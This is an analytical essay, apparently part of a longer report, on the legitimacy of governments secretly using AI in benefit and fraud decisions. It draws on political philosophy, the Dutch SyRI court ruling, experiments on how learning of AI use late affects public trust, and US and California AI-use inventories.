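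CMS therefore asked questions and threatened consequences within weeks, which is more than Australian officials did about Robodebt for years. Hanson rightly notes that the letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care. But patients, doctors and most of Congress could not judge CMS's oversight, because the last of these warnings did not become public until seven months after CMS sent it. As with the Arkansas algorithm, outsiders needed a lawsuit to learn how the system was working. They still know little about the AI itself, and EFF wrote in September that important questions about it remained open.

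Congress has voted directly on the pilot once, in July, when the Senate voted 50 to 46, along party lines, against taking up a resolution to repeal it. A month earlier, a House committee had approved a ban on funding the pilot, but that bill stalled, and Congress instead passed a temporary spending law that keeps the pilot running. That law expires on December 11, 2026, so legislators can decide again in the next spending bill whether the pilot should continue.

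## Whether secrecy by itself makes a decision illegitimate

Secrecy about Medicare's pilot did practical harm because it hid delays and refusals that patients and doctors could have challenged together. It is harder to say what would be wrong with a hidden system that worked well.

Suppose officers at the disability office wrongly refused the benefit to 3,000 people a year. The office then hands their job to an AI system without anyone outside the office knowing. The system never wrongly refuses anyone, and it makes fewer wrongful payments than the officers did.

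One fault is that an officer still signs letters saying "I have considered your claim" when he hasn't. The office could correct that without disclosing the delegation, by sending unsigned letters that give only the result and the legal test. Every letter would then be true and every refusal correct, so any remaining fault must lie in the secrecy or in how the office got its power.

### Seeing that a decision is fair

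In his 2008 book *The Constitution of Equality*, the political philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that governments should give everyone's interests equal weight, and that people must be able to see that they do. People disagree about what justice requires, make mistakes about it and tend to favour their own interests, so a claimant has little reason to take an office's fairness on trust. Christiano therefore thinks a just decision is defective if people can't see that it is just. He doesn't think that openness improves an unjust decision, or that everything has to be open. A court may have good reason to hear a case against a child in private.

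Christiano wrote mainly about legislatures, but his argument can be extended to offices that apply the law. Such an office has authority because it carries out what the legislature decided. *Publicity*, the requirement that the reasons for an exercise of public power be open to those subject to it, then leads to three conditions for a legitimate decision:

1. It serves the ends that the legislature chose.
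2. It rests on reasons that connect those ends to the facts of the case.
3. The person affected, and others with a stake in the decision, can get those reasons.

The secret system meets the first condition by assumption, but whether it meets the second depends on how it works. Police may fine a driver because a camera recorded her speeding, but not because she drives a sports car and sports-car drivers speed more often. Fining her because of her car would be wrong even if she had been speeding. A system that refuses a claim because officers usually refused similar people has the same fault, but one that applies the legal test to the hospital's letter might not.

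The system fails the third condition. The obvious purpose of that condition is to let people check the first one, and in this example we know that the office is carrying out the law, but the claimants don't. Suppose the next region's office also uses a secret system, which wrongly refuses 3,000 people a year, and sends out identical letters. A claimant in the first region who trusts her letter is right only by luck, because she would have trusted the other office just as much.

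The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* that reasonably competent members of a political community must be able to determine whether officials are using power properly and had the right to use it. In one of his examples, a town secretly picks 1,000 litter constables by computer and keeps no record of the choice. One of them tells you to pick up some litter. Even if the computer did choose him, he can't prove it, so he has hardly given you a reason to obey. Lazar concludes that the town failed to give the constables authority.

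The example is convincing for orders, because a person has to decide whether to obey them. It fits a benefit refusal less well, since the refusal takes effect whatever the claimant thinks of it. But she still has to decide whether to appeal, which is hard if she doesn't know how the office reached its decision.

Lazar also thinks that if you can't tell whether officials are treating you as an equal, then they aren't. This seems too strong, because an office that weighs a woman's evidence carefully treats her better than one that ignores it, even if she never finds out which she dealt with. It is more plausible that fair treatment merely lacks something valuable when nobody can recognise it. That makes the secret office worse than an open one with the same results, but probably not worse than the old office with its 3,000 wrongful refusals.

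In Lazar's view, officials owe explanations mainly to the whole political community, which makes the requirement easier to meet. The office would have to let citizens find out how the system decides and be able to explain a particular case if asked, but it wouldn't have to send out 100,000 detailed explanations a year.

In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher described a related problem that disclosure alone can't solve, which he called the "threat of algocracy", or rule by algorithm. He modelled it on the old objection to rule by experts that people can reasonably refuse to obey those who claim to know best if they can't assess the claim themselves. Even if an algorithm decides better than people do, they might be unable to follow its reasoning or take a meaningful part in the decision. Danaher doubted that societies could either resist such systems or adapt people and systems to each other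 without losing other things they value.

His worry applies even to a system that everybody knows about. If nobody can find the reasons for a decision inside the system, a partial remedy is for the government to explain publicly why it adopted the system and to let people appeal to someone who doesn't rely on it. That should be enough for many individual claims, because a tribunal can read the medical evidence afresh. It would work less well if AI systems also wrote the policy, since the tribunal would have no separate legal test to apply. The remedy isn't available for a hidden system, because the office can't publicly justify something it is concealing.

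### Who gave the office its power

The managers of the secret office might defend it by pointing to its results. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, think this defence confuses legitimacy with using power well. They borrow Lazar's distinction between who holds power, how they use it and what they use it for. Accuracy, fairness and efficiency describe how someone uses power, so they can't show that this person was entitled to it. If you invest carefully and your friend wastes his money, you would manage his finances better than he does, but that doesn't give you the right to take them over.

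Stone and Mittelstadt also object to treating legitimacy as public acceptance. People can be wrong about an institution, as they were about Enron and Volkswagen before the scandals. They may be especially likely to misjudge automated systems, which look objective and become hard to question once they are part of daily life.

Their criticism of acceptance is sound, but they are less fair to Calo and Citron, whom they accuse of treating expertise as a source of legitimacy. Calo and Citron asked why legislatures give agencies power, and expertise was part of their answer. If you hire an accountant for her skill and she quietly passes your books to someone else, you can reasonably object that you didn't agree to this. Her skill alone never gave her a right to see your books, but it was a condition of your permission.

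The secret office has a serious problem under Stone and Mittelstadt's own test. The legislature gave the power to decide claims to officers. Automation may give some of that power to a company's engineers, for example if they set the cut-off score. Stone and Mittelstadt think such a new power relation needs its own authorisation. Claimants' consent can't provide it, because they can't consent to a system they haven't heard of, and a disabled person without an income can't take her claim elsewhere. Democratic authorisation is more promising, because legislators and regulators could set general limits and leave technical choices to experts, as they already do with insurance companies.

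On this view, the office's basic fault is using a system nobody authorised, and secrecy matters because it keeps legislators from deciding whether to authorise it. But the managers would have an authorisation of sorts if the legislature had passed a law years ago letting the office decide claims by any suitable method. Lazar compares authorisation to consent, which is worth little if the person giving it doesn't know what she is agreeing to. Legislators don't have to understand the software, but they should at least know that an AI system may decide claims and who will set its cut-off.

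How much more they need to know probably depends on the decision. *Automated Public Decision-Making and Democratic Legitimacy* (Erman, 2025) suggests that simple rule-based software may be acceptable for routine, low-stakes cases if it is transparent and accountable, while decisions that involve value judgements call for more deliberation and public involvement. A disputed disability claim is closer to the second kind.

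### Objections to requiring openness

Human reasoning is opaque too. A police officer who recognises a suspect can't explain how he did it, and officials sometimes give tidy reasons for decisions they made on instinct. Lazar replies that citizens need to know what procedure an official followed, what evidence he used, whether he treated similar cases alike and whether he had the authority to decide, but they don't need to know what went on in his head. An office can answer the same questions about an AI system. The opacity of human reasoning may be a reason to tolerate AI systems that nobody fully understands, but it doesn't justify hiding their use.

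The objection that results matter more than reasons is harder to answer. Most patients would choose a treatment that works over one their doctors can explain. Lazar agrees, but thinks medicine has advantages that many uses of power lack. Trials can measure whether a treatment works, patients often have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients both want the patient to get better. But no trial can establish how disabled someone must be to deserve support, and officials under pressure to save money have somewhat different aims from claimants.

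The objection is more serious if openness would mean losing the better results. Suppose the office's managers expect parliament to ban the system if it finds out, which would bring back 3,000 wrongful refusals a year. Lazar accepts that a good enough purpose can sometimes justify using power illegitimately, and keeping 3,000 disabled people from being left without an income might be one. But the managers would be relying on their own belief that the system is accurate, and that its accuracy matters more than whatever worries parliament. The law professor David Pozen similarly argues in *Deep Secrecy* (2010) that officials who keep state secrets may know the facts better than anyone, but have no special skill in weighing the competing values. The managers could also get most of the benefit openly, by asking parliament to let the system recheck every refusal.

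When a claimant appeals, an official could instead read the file and write a proper account of why the refusal was correct. Lazar distinguishes such a justification from an explanation of how the office actually reached the decision. The difference matters most in borderline cases. Suppose two women send in nearly identical medical evidence, and the system pays one and refuses the other because their doctors phrased things differently. A good official could justify either result convincingly, and neither woman would learn that the office had treated like cases differently.

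Giving reasons later makes more sense when the government has to act in secret. *Liberty, Secrecy, and the Right of Assessment* proposes that where secrecy rules out full transparency, the government should have to justify afterwards any interference with fundamental rights. That suits a phone tap, which is useless if the suspect knows about it, but the disability office doesn't need secrecy to do its work.

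Fraud investigators have a better case for secrecy, because people who know how a system works can sometimes cheat it. Suppose a system flags homes that use very little water, since a person who claims to live there may really live with a partner somewhere else. If the government publishes that indicator, a cheat can leave a tap running. But it could publish a good deal without helping him much:

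| What the government publishes | How an honest person can use it | How a cheat can use it |
|---|---|---|
| That it uses the system | She can ask whether it affected her | He learns little, since he already expects checks |
| Which records it combines | She can have wrong entries corrected | He gains something only if he can falsify those records |
| How often it is wrong, and about whom | She can object if it often fails people like her | He gains almost nothing |
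| The exact indicators and their weights | She can show which one misled the system | He can avoid the ones that are easy to fake |

The gaming objection therefore supports keeping some details secret, mostly those in the last row. Even these don't have to be kept from everyone. In Lazar's example, an army that uses AI against an enemy can't explain its decisions to that enemy, but it can explain them in a secure setting to the representatives who oversee it.

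The objection that disclosure helps people cheat is also weaker for ordinary claims than for fraud checks. If a benefit depends on whether a claimant can walk 50 metres, publishing that test only helps her pass it if she lies, and she could lie to an officer too. If she could raise her score by having her doctor write "chronic" more often, the system would be measuring the wrong thing. Secrecy might then reduce the cheating, but it would also keep outsiders from finding the flaw.

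### Hiding a system and hiding its details

Pozen distinguishes between shallow and deep government secrets. A secret is *shallow* if people know that officials are withholding something, and *deep* if they don't know there is anything to ask about. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele introduced the terms in 1988 for disputes between private parties, such as the two sides of a contract. Citizens can challenge a shallow secret by demanding the information or voting against the officials who keep it. Officials never have to defend a deep secret, because citizens don't know it exists and so can't challenge it in these ways.

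Pozen treats the depth of a government secret as a matter of degree that depends on how many people know of the secret, what kinds of people they are, how much they know and when they learn it. If the disability office told only the national auditor about its system, the secret would be less deep even if the public still knew nothing about it. An auditor has different training and loyalties from the office's managers and can object to things they take for granted.

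The depth of a secret also depends on how broadly one describes it. Everyone knows that governments use computers, so an office could insist that its AI system was never secret. Pozen doesn't fully solve this problem, but he stresses whether people have notice of what officials are withholding. A claimant who knows only that the office has computers wouldn't think to ask whether one of them decided her claim.

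### When a secret can be justified

In 1795, Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if officials could not publicly admit the principle behind it. Taken literally, this test would forbid too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) points out that police who announced the date of a raid on the mafia would find nobody there, but the raid isn't unjust. The police could, however, openly defend a more general rule that lets them keep raid dates secret.

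The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1999), in *Democratic Secrecy*, built his defence of secrecy on this kind of rule. Mokrosinska (2018), in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, finds two conditions in his essay: the secrecy must be necessary, and there must be "second order publicity about first order secrecy", meaning that the policy of keeping the secret is public, so that people can debate it. For example, drivers don't know which unmarked cars belong to the police, but they know that unmarked police cars exist and can campaign to abolish them.

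By contrast, the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that secrecy could sometimes make an action right, and that this opinion should itself stay fairly secret. A government that followed him therefore could not ask voters whether they agreed with his view.

Thompson's approach has its own weakness, because almost any secret looks acceptable under a vague enough rule. Few people would object to "officials may keep secrets that serve the public". So the rule being debated has to be specific enough for people to see what they might dislike about it. Suppose parliament debates whether the disability office may use AI without telling individual claimants, and votes to allow it. The system's existence is then public, which is a big improvement, but the arrangement would still fail Thompson's condition of necessity unless the office could name a legitimate task it couldn't do if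 it told claimants.

Thompson also recognised that officials can't ask the public to approve a particular secret without revealing it, so they can never be certain that the public would have agreed. Pozen thinks secrecy can still have democratic support if the public has expressly granted the power to keep certain secrets, officials use that power faithfully, and someone reviews what they did. The reviewer should come from outside the office that keeps the secret, since its managers are unlikely to find that they hid too much.

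Mokrosinska argues that the principles behind the public's right to know also permit some secrets. People disagree about which government information they need, so legislators have to set out in law what must be disclosed, and the government may keep the rest secret. This is a good defence of the exemptions in a freedom of information law, but it doesn't cover an AI system that legislators have never heard of, because they can't have decided whether it must be disclosed.

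### The Dutch fraud-detection system

A Dutch court case tested how much secrecy a public law can justify. The government used a system called SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) to look for benefits fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. According to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), public bodies such as municipalities and the tax authority could ask the social affairs minister to combine their records on people's work, taxes, property, housing and other matters. SyRI then produced "risk reports" on people who seemed worth investigating.

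The government used similar methods before legislation that took effect in 2014 gave SyRI a legal basis. One early project compared water use with the living situation of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. Of 21 projects completed between 2008 and 2014 that used SyRI or its forerunners, 19 focused on particular neighbourhoods.

SyRI's existence was therefore no secret, and anyone could read in the law which kinds of records it could use. The risk model, meaning the patterns in those records that counted as suspicious, was a shallow secret, because people knew that it existed but not what was in it. The government didn't notify people individually when it filed a risk report on them, although it kept a register and would tell those who asked. For a family in one of the targeted neighbourhoods, the report was close to a deep secret, because they would have had to suspect that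 there was something to ask about.

In 2018 a coalition of civil society groups and two writers sued, and the country's largest trade union federation later joined them. Because they had a law to challenge, they did not need to find someone who knew they had been flagged by SyRI. Privacy First, one of the claimants, says pressure from the lawsuit led several municipalities, including Rotterdam, to stop using SyRI in 2019.

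The state refused to reveal SyRI's risk model because people who knew it could adjust their behaviour. This gaming objection is reasonable for an indicator like low water use, but the state applied it to the whole model and to every audience. An interview published before the judgment, the Asser Institute's *Curtailing the surveillance state*, noted that the model was secret from the judges as well as the claimants. The ministry described SyRI as a system that compared a limited set of records, while the coalition described large-scale data mining and risk profiling. Without the model, the judges couldn't verify the ministry's description.

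On February 5, 2020, the court ruled that the legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. It accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" and that the balance between preventing fraud and protecting privacy was unfair. Human Rights Watch (2020) reported that the court was not persuaded that the authorities had to hide how the model worked, and that the secrecy made it nearly impossible for people under suspicion to challenge an investigation. The government did not appeal.

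The ruling fits Thompson's conditions fairly well, although the court was applying privacy law rather than a theory of legitimacy. Parliament had publicly authorised the system, but the state never showed that so much secrecy was necessary. The state also gave the judges too little information to check how it was using its power. The court rejected the legislation "in its current form", which leaves room for a fraud-detection system with some secret indicators. The state would have had a better case if it had published SyRI's error rates, told people about their risk reports once an investigation was over, and let an independent body inspect the indicators in confidence.

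## How the public reacts to AI decisions and to learning of them late

The Hague court ruled only on whether SyRI was lawful. To study whether people accept such systems, researchers usually describe an arrangement to them and ask what they think of it. This works for AI systems that an agency admits to using. The public cannot react to a hidden system until somebody reveals it, so other experiments compare people who learn about AI at the start with people who learn about it late.

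### Faster service and less control

In a British survey experiment, 1,198 people read three short descriptions of how a country might handle tax returns, welfare applications and bail. The researchers randomly chose one of five versions of each description. After each description, participants used scales from 1 to 7 to rate their trust in the government and their feeling that the country was losing control over important decisions.

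| What participants read | Trust in government | Feeling of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI brings benefits such as speed | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI brings benefits, but the office can no longer manage without it | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI brings benefits, but its decisions are hard to challenge | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI brings benefits, but nobody can tell how it decides | 2.66 | 5.43 |

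People who read only about the benefits trusted the government more but felt less in control. Reading about any one drawback erased that gain in trust and lowered trust by about as much again. Of those who read that the office depended on its AI, 81.6% reported a lack of control, compared with 45.4% of those who read about human officials. About two-thirds or more of those who read about a drawback wanted the state to use less AI.

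(The paper also gives 45.4% as the share who wanted *more* AI after reading about human officials. One of the two figures could be a copying slip. But the paper's regression results imply about 44% for the second, and an average of 4.14 is consistent with the first, so it may be a coincidence.)

The gain in trust may have little to do with AI. The descriptions of human officials emphasized their delays and mistakes. Officials took four to six weeks, and sometimes months, to process welfare applications, while the AI system often approved simple ones within a day. No version described officials who worked quickly, so participants may just have been responding to faster service.

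The drawbacks were just as vivid. In the welfare version about contesting decisions, officials formally approve every decision, but staff cuts leave them no time to review most of them, and an AI system also handles the first appeal. This is very close to the undeclared signature, except that participants know about it. Most people would probably feel less in control after reading such a gloomy account.

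Even so, trust in this version wasn't clearly lower than trust in human welfare officials. It averaged 2.77, compared with 2.97 for the officials, a difference that could be due to chance, although the feeling of lost control rose from 4.24 to 5.38. Perhaps people already have little trust in a slow welfare office run by humans. The trust questions also covered whether the government acts in citizens' interests and makes quick, good decisions. As with the polls on the European Central Bank, the answers may reflect satisfaction more than a belief in the government's right to decide.

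The researchers suggest that governments could suffer "failure by success". Early gains win public acceptance, so governments use AI more widely, and people then learn about the drawbacks and withdraw their trust. The experiment supports the last step. It can't show whether wider use makes people more aware of the drawbacks or more used to the system, because participants reacted to a few paragraphs in a survey that typically took six and a half minutes. Participants also never discovered that a government had been hiding something from them.

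People may also never learn about the drawbacks. Niu (2026) argues that when officials rely on AI tools for their facts, the public may become less likely to hear about failures, even if failures are no less likely to happen. Niu also warns, drawing on the history of imperial China, that rulers can keep formal authority while the practical capacity to govern moves elsewhere. If Niu is right, the public could credit an agency for successes without blaming it for failures. Niu does not measure this effect, but Robodebt makes it believable, since unpublished tribunal rulings kept other recipients from learning of the error.

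### Whether AI assists officials or replaces them

Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, tested how much it matters whether humans still take part in a decision. They asked 572 people to judge EU policymaking by politicians alone, by an AI system alone, and by politicians together with an AI system.

People rated the existing arrangement, in which politicians decide alone, highest on input legitimacy. On throughput and output legitimacy, they rated politicians working with AI no differently from politicians alone. They tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate.

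This gives an agency a good reason to keep an official's name on its letters. If it tells the public that "officials decide with the help of AI", people will probably picture an official who reads the file, and most will find that acceptable. But if the official handles 200 files a day, they would be approving something close to the arrangement they reject. Surveys about "AI-assisted" decisions therefore give an agency little support unless the questions describe what its officials do.

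Starke and Lünich's participants judged EU policy, not the handling of their own benefit claims, and did so before ChatGPT existed. Later surveys suggest that the type of decision matters. *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, which uses German data, found that people were sceptical of AI in politics overall. Those more committed to liberal democracy supported it less, but only in high-level politics. So people may object on democratic principle to AI that sets national policy but apply other standards to AI that processes claims. In a 2024 Portuguese survey covered in the review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), transparency and strong regulation came out as most important for building trust in AI in public administration.

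### Whether explanations make people accept a decision

De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht (2020) argue in *Artificial intelligence, transparency, and public decision-making* that transparency is more likely to win public acceptance of AI decisions if it means a short statement of reasons rather than the release of the whole source code. They recall a sketch from the British comedy *Little Britain* in which an official types in a claimant's details, waits a moment and announces, "Computer says no." Showing him an inscrutable algorithm would only make the scene more absurd.

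Full openness would mean publishing how officials set and weighed the system's goals, how programmers built and tested it, and how the office uses it. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht propose that officials justify what they did at each stage, without releasing every record, and say who is accountable for the decision.

That advice is sensible for a letter to a claimant, who needs to know which part of her evidence fell short. But they ask what makes people accept a decision, and a fluent justification can persuade people even if it isn't the real reason. An auditor checking whether the stated reasons are the real ones will need the test results and records that the claimant can do without.

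In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay (2026) found that seeing other people's reasons can also help. Fulay's system used an AI interviewer to collect personal experiences related to policy questions, then displayed them alongside predicted support for each policy. In an experiment with 181 people, those who explored the display saw the decisions as more legitimate and trusted the process more, even though every participant faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. This result is encouraging for public votes and consultations, but such a display would help much less after a failed disability claim, because claimants can't learn from other people's experiences how the office assessed their own.

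### Admitting to AI and being caught with it

An agency can't explain its AI system without admitting that it has one, and that admission may reduce trust. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people had less trust in those who disclosed using AI. The experiments had over 5,000 participants, according to Verdict, and covered people such as professors, supervisors and analysts, as well as investment funds. According to AZ Big Media, Schilke and Reimann think the damage often extends beyond the individual to a team's cohesion or a brand's credibility.

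Disclosing AI use reduced trust even when the user said that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed its output, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. *The transparency dilemma* found that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The loss was smaller, but still present, among participants who liked technology and thought AI accurate. Trust fell more when a third party exposed someone's undisclosed AI use than when the person disclosed it.

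In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann used written interviews and a further experiment to study why people lose trust in someone who discloses using AI. That person's way of working seems less normal, they seem less committed to the job, and the result seems less authentically theirs. Schilke and Reimann warn that this loss of trust gives people a reason to hide their AI use, and that it harms those who follow disclosure rules even if their work is just as good.

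It is hard to know how much of this applies to government. People don't expect an official to express his personality in a benefit decision, so authenticity probably matters less than it does for a designer. Commitment may matter more, because claimants expect the official to have read their files. They also can't take their claims to another office, so they may keep dealing with an agency they no longer trust.

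*The AI Transparency Trap*, an article on the website of Van Buren County, Michigan, draws on these findings to warn staff that disclosing AI use in a recycling bulletin could undo the trust the bulletin was meant to build. It also calls later exposure "catastrophic", which is a stronger claim than the experiments support. The county's own policy, adopted in March 2025, requires clear labels on AI output meant for the public. Yet the article ends by asking whether AI helped to write it and jokingly answers, "uhm, maybe", so readers can't tell whether the county followed its own policy.

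The article also mentions that people trust an AI system working alone more than a person who used one. This is compatible with Starke and Lünich's seemingly opposite finding because the questions were different. A person can think less of a colleague for taking a shortcut with AI and still want politicians, rather than software, to run the EU.

### A test with a public health agency

The closest test of late discovery in government used posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. In December 2024, for *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues showed 1,500 American adults four real CDC posts on subjects such as strep throat and skin cancer. As far as the researchers knew, the CDC had made the posts without AI, so any difference in reactions came from what participants were told about them.

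Some participants saw no mention of AI, and others saw a statement that the CDC hadn't used it. Two groups saw a label saying AI had edited or generated the post. The last group saw no label, but after the fourth post they read that, according to news reports, the CDC had used AI for messages like these and had decided not to disclose it.

An early AI label had almost no effect on how trustworthy people thought the CDC was, lowering its rating by an estimated 0.01 points on a seven-point scale, from an average of 5.62. Among those who learned of the AI use late, the rating fell by 0.51 points. The early label made the posts slightly less credible, by 0.18 points. The word "edited" worked no better than "generated". Participants didn't suspect AI when nobody mentioned it.

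Long and colleagues also report that people who saw an early label had 17% lower odds of answering a question correctly. They describe this as learning 17% less from the posts, which overstates the effect. Participants got about 79% of the questions right on average, and odds 17% lower than that would still mean about 76%. A health agency might care about a loss of three percentage points.

The late group's large loss of trust has more than one possible cause, because those participants learned about the AI late, learned about it from journalists, and were also told that the CDC had chosen to stay silent. An agency that disclosed its use of AI on its own after a few months might lose less trust, but the experiment can't show how much less.

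Experiments on news had similar results. *Perceptions of AI-generated news* (Long, 2025) found that an AI byline at the start had no significant effect on credibility among 997 people, while late disclosure of concealed AI use damaged the credibility of both the article and its source. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, 2026), a study of only 40 readers, found that a detailed disclosure reduced trust but a one-line disclosure did not. Both kinds of disclosure made readers check sources more often. If disclosure similarly led a claimant to look harder at the reasons for her refusal, it would have served its purpose even if it lowered her trust.

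Evidence from workplaces, news and public health fairly consistently shows that late exposure does more damage than early disclosure. The evidence is mixed on whether early disclosure does any damage at all. For the CDC, early disclosure hurt the message a little and left trust in the agency about the same.

This evidence all concerns messages, articles and other people's work. *Enhancing Communication Quality between Government and Citizens* (Zhang and Nie, 2026) studied AI-modified messages between civil servants and citizens and concluded that fears of AI flattening their emotional tone may be overstated. It doesn't show how people react when AI made the decision that a message conveys. No participant in these experiments learned that an AI system had secretly refused them something they needed. That discovery would presumably make people angrier, and their anger might depend on whether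 the refusal was wrong.

Attitudes may also soften as AI becomes ordinary at work. Schilke and Reimann don't know whether the penalty for disclosure will fade, according to a University of Arizona article. The article also says that the threat of exposure can make people follow a disclosure rule if the organisation enforces it strictly.

### When an agency gains by staying silent

Some simple arithmetic shows why that threat matters. Suppose an agency cares only about public trust. It loses $d$ if it discloses its AI system now, and $e$ if somebody else exposes the system later. If the chance of exposure is $p$, staying silent has an expected cost of $p \times e$, so the agency does better to disclose when

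$$p > \frac{d}{e}$$

With the CDC estimates, $d$, the loss from early disclosure, is 0.01 and $e$ is 0.51, so disclosure is the better choice if the chance of exposure is above 2%. But within the experiment's margin of error, $d$ could be as high as about 0.17, and the chance of exposure would then have to be above 33%.

The answer also depends on who is choosing. If the chance of exposure is 5% a year and $d$ is 0.17, a manager who expects to leave in two years faces much less risk than an agency that will use the system for ten.

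| Who chooses | Chance of exposure in that time | Expected loss from silence | Loss from disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager who leaves after 2 years | 10% | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Agency that keeps the system for 10 years | 40% | 0.20 | 0.17 |

The manager gains by keeping quiet, although the agency would be better off if he disclosed. The agency's successors would pay for his silence.

This is an illustration, not a forecast. It applies reactions to posts about sore throats to decisions about people's incomes, and it treats a loss of trust ten years from now as equal to one today. Exposure can also bring lawsuits and compensation, as it did with Robodebt, which would make silence more damaging. But managers who expect parliament to ban the system after learning of it will count the ban as part of $d$. If they think disclosure would hurt them more than exposure, they will not disclose, however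 likely exposure is.

An agency can also make exposure less likely, for example by sending the same letters as before and keeping no record of which cases involved AI. In the ten-year example, cutting the chance of exposure from 40% to 10% would reduce the expected loss from 0.20 to 0.05. Under the formula this is a gain, even though the agency has only hidden its use of AI more effectively.

A calculation that favours silence therefore can't settle what the agency owes the public. Suppose the chance of exposure is only 1%, low enough that the calculation favours silence even with the original CDC estimates. Exposure is that unlikely because claimants can't tell that AI was involved, which also means they can't challenge what it did. If a woman is wrongly refused and never appeals, the agency loses no trust, so the calculation leaves out her lost income. The public's continued trust also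 wouldn't show that the agency had the right to decide claims in this way.

A result in favour of disclosure is welcome in practice, but it is a weak basis for a duty to disclose. If the agency's only reason to tell claimants about the AI system were fear of exposure, it would have no reason to tell them once it learned to keep the secret better.

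## Rules that make governments tell the public

A manager who benefits from keeping an AI system quiet probably won't disclose it voluntarily, so several governments now require their agencies to publish what they use. Most keep a public register, while Australia asks each agency for a general statement. In nearly every case the agency itself decides whether it has to report a system, and it usually faces no penalty if it gets this wrong.

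### The US federal inventories

The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 requires American agencies to list their uses of AI, a duty that lasts five years. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets the details. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21, has applied since April 3, 2025, and binds independent regulators as well as ordinary departments. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, publishes its *AI Use Case Inventory* under the memorandum, so a body can be insulated from politicians and still have to disclose its AI.

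Agencies must list every use of AI, from systems still in development to those just retired. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) asks what problem each system is meant to solve, what it produces, who supplied it and whether it involves personal information. If a high-impact system is fully in use, the agency must also report whether it has tested the system, assessed its effects and given people a way to appeal.

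The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies have their own exemptions, and all agencies can leave out national security systems and most research. They may also withhold anything that freedom of information law would protect, but not to hide inefficiency, lawbreaking or embarrassment. Outsiders can't do much to enforce the rules, because OMB wrote into the memorandum that it creates no rights for the public.

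Most agencies file inventories of their AI uses. The completed 2025 inventory covered 56 agencies, according to Government Executive. Some missed the January 28, 2026, deadline for posting a public version. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, first released its list, EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026), on February 10.

The inventory entries themselves are a bigger problem. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) says that the descriptions are typically one sentence long and that agencies apply the high-impact label inconsistently. The totals support the second criticism. According to Global Government Forum, the Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 high-impact uses. That is nearly half of the 445 across the government, and 59% of the department's own uses, compared with 7% of uses at all other agencies. A department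 that runs hospitals should have a higher share, but an eightfold difference is hard to explain when other agencies screen immigrants and check benefit claims.

In September 2026 the Small Business Administration's inspector general told the agency to classify its high-impact AI uses better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

The "high-impact" label matters because M-25-21's one strong sanction applies only to systems that carry it. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to put minimum safeguards in place for high-impact systems, and they must stop using any such system that lacks them unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver. As the deadline approached, several parts of the Justice Department had not yet completed their assessments, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*, which reviewed the department's inventory. An agency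 that decides a system isn't high-impact avoids both the safeguards and the sanction.

The memorandum requires agencies to publish a summary of each "determination and waiver", with reasons, but OMB's later reporting instructions set a publication date only for the waivers. The determinations would be more useful to an outsider, because in them an agency has to explain why it considers a system not to be high-impact when OMB presumes that it is.

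### California's zero

California has a narrower register with a firmer legal basis. Under *Section 11546.45.5* of the California Government Code (2024), the state's Department of Technology must inventory every "high-risk automated decision system" that state agencies use, buy or propose. It must report to two legislative committees by January 1 each year, until the duty lapses in 2029.

The law treats a system as high-risk if it assists or replaces a discretionary decision with a legal or similarly significant effect, for example on someone's job, housing or health care. The inventory must describe the decisions each system supports, the alternatives to it, the data it uses and any safeguards. The law does not cover the courts, the legislature, the University of California or most boards. It does not exempt trade secrets, but it also does not penalize an agency that reports nothing.

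For the first report, *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), the California Department of Technology emailed 204 agencies a form that defined the term. None of the 198 responses listed a high-risk system.

This was hard to believe. As Johnson points out in *California Admits Using High-Risk AI*, written for the news site CalMatters, the state's prisons had used a risk assessment called COMPAS for at least a decade. The employment department's fraud detection system had paused benefits for 600,000 people between Christmas and New Year in 2020.

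The next report, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), came out in June, more than five months late. It lists six systems in use. Three assess prisoners and people on parole, one looks for fraudulent unemployment claims, and two help California State University catch students who cheat on exams or submit AI-written essays. It also lists an unfinished tool that checks whether cannabis packaging appeals to children, and an abandoned experiment in screening job applicants.

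According to Johnson, the department attributed the increase to more thorough checks, including meetings at which it questioned agencies about their systems. That can't be the whole explanation, because by its own account the department interviewed agencies that had already reported a high-risk system, to confirm that the system met the definition. Agencies put forward 15 systems and then withdrew seven, so the interviews shortened the list. They don't explain why agencies that had listed nothing a year earlier now reported systems.

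The more likely reasons are that the department answered agencies' questions during the survey and let them add systems after the deadline. CalMatters had also publicly doubted the zero in May 2025, which probably made a second zero embarrassing. Still, 165 agencies answered the second survey without ever listing a system. The report doesn't describe any interviews with them, and it seems nobody checked whether any had misread the definition.

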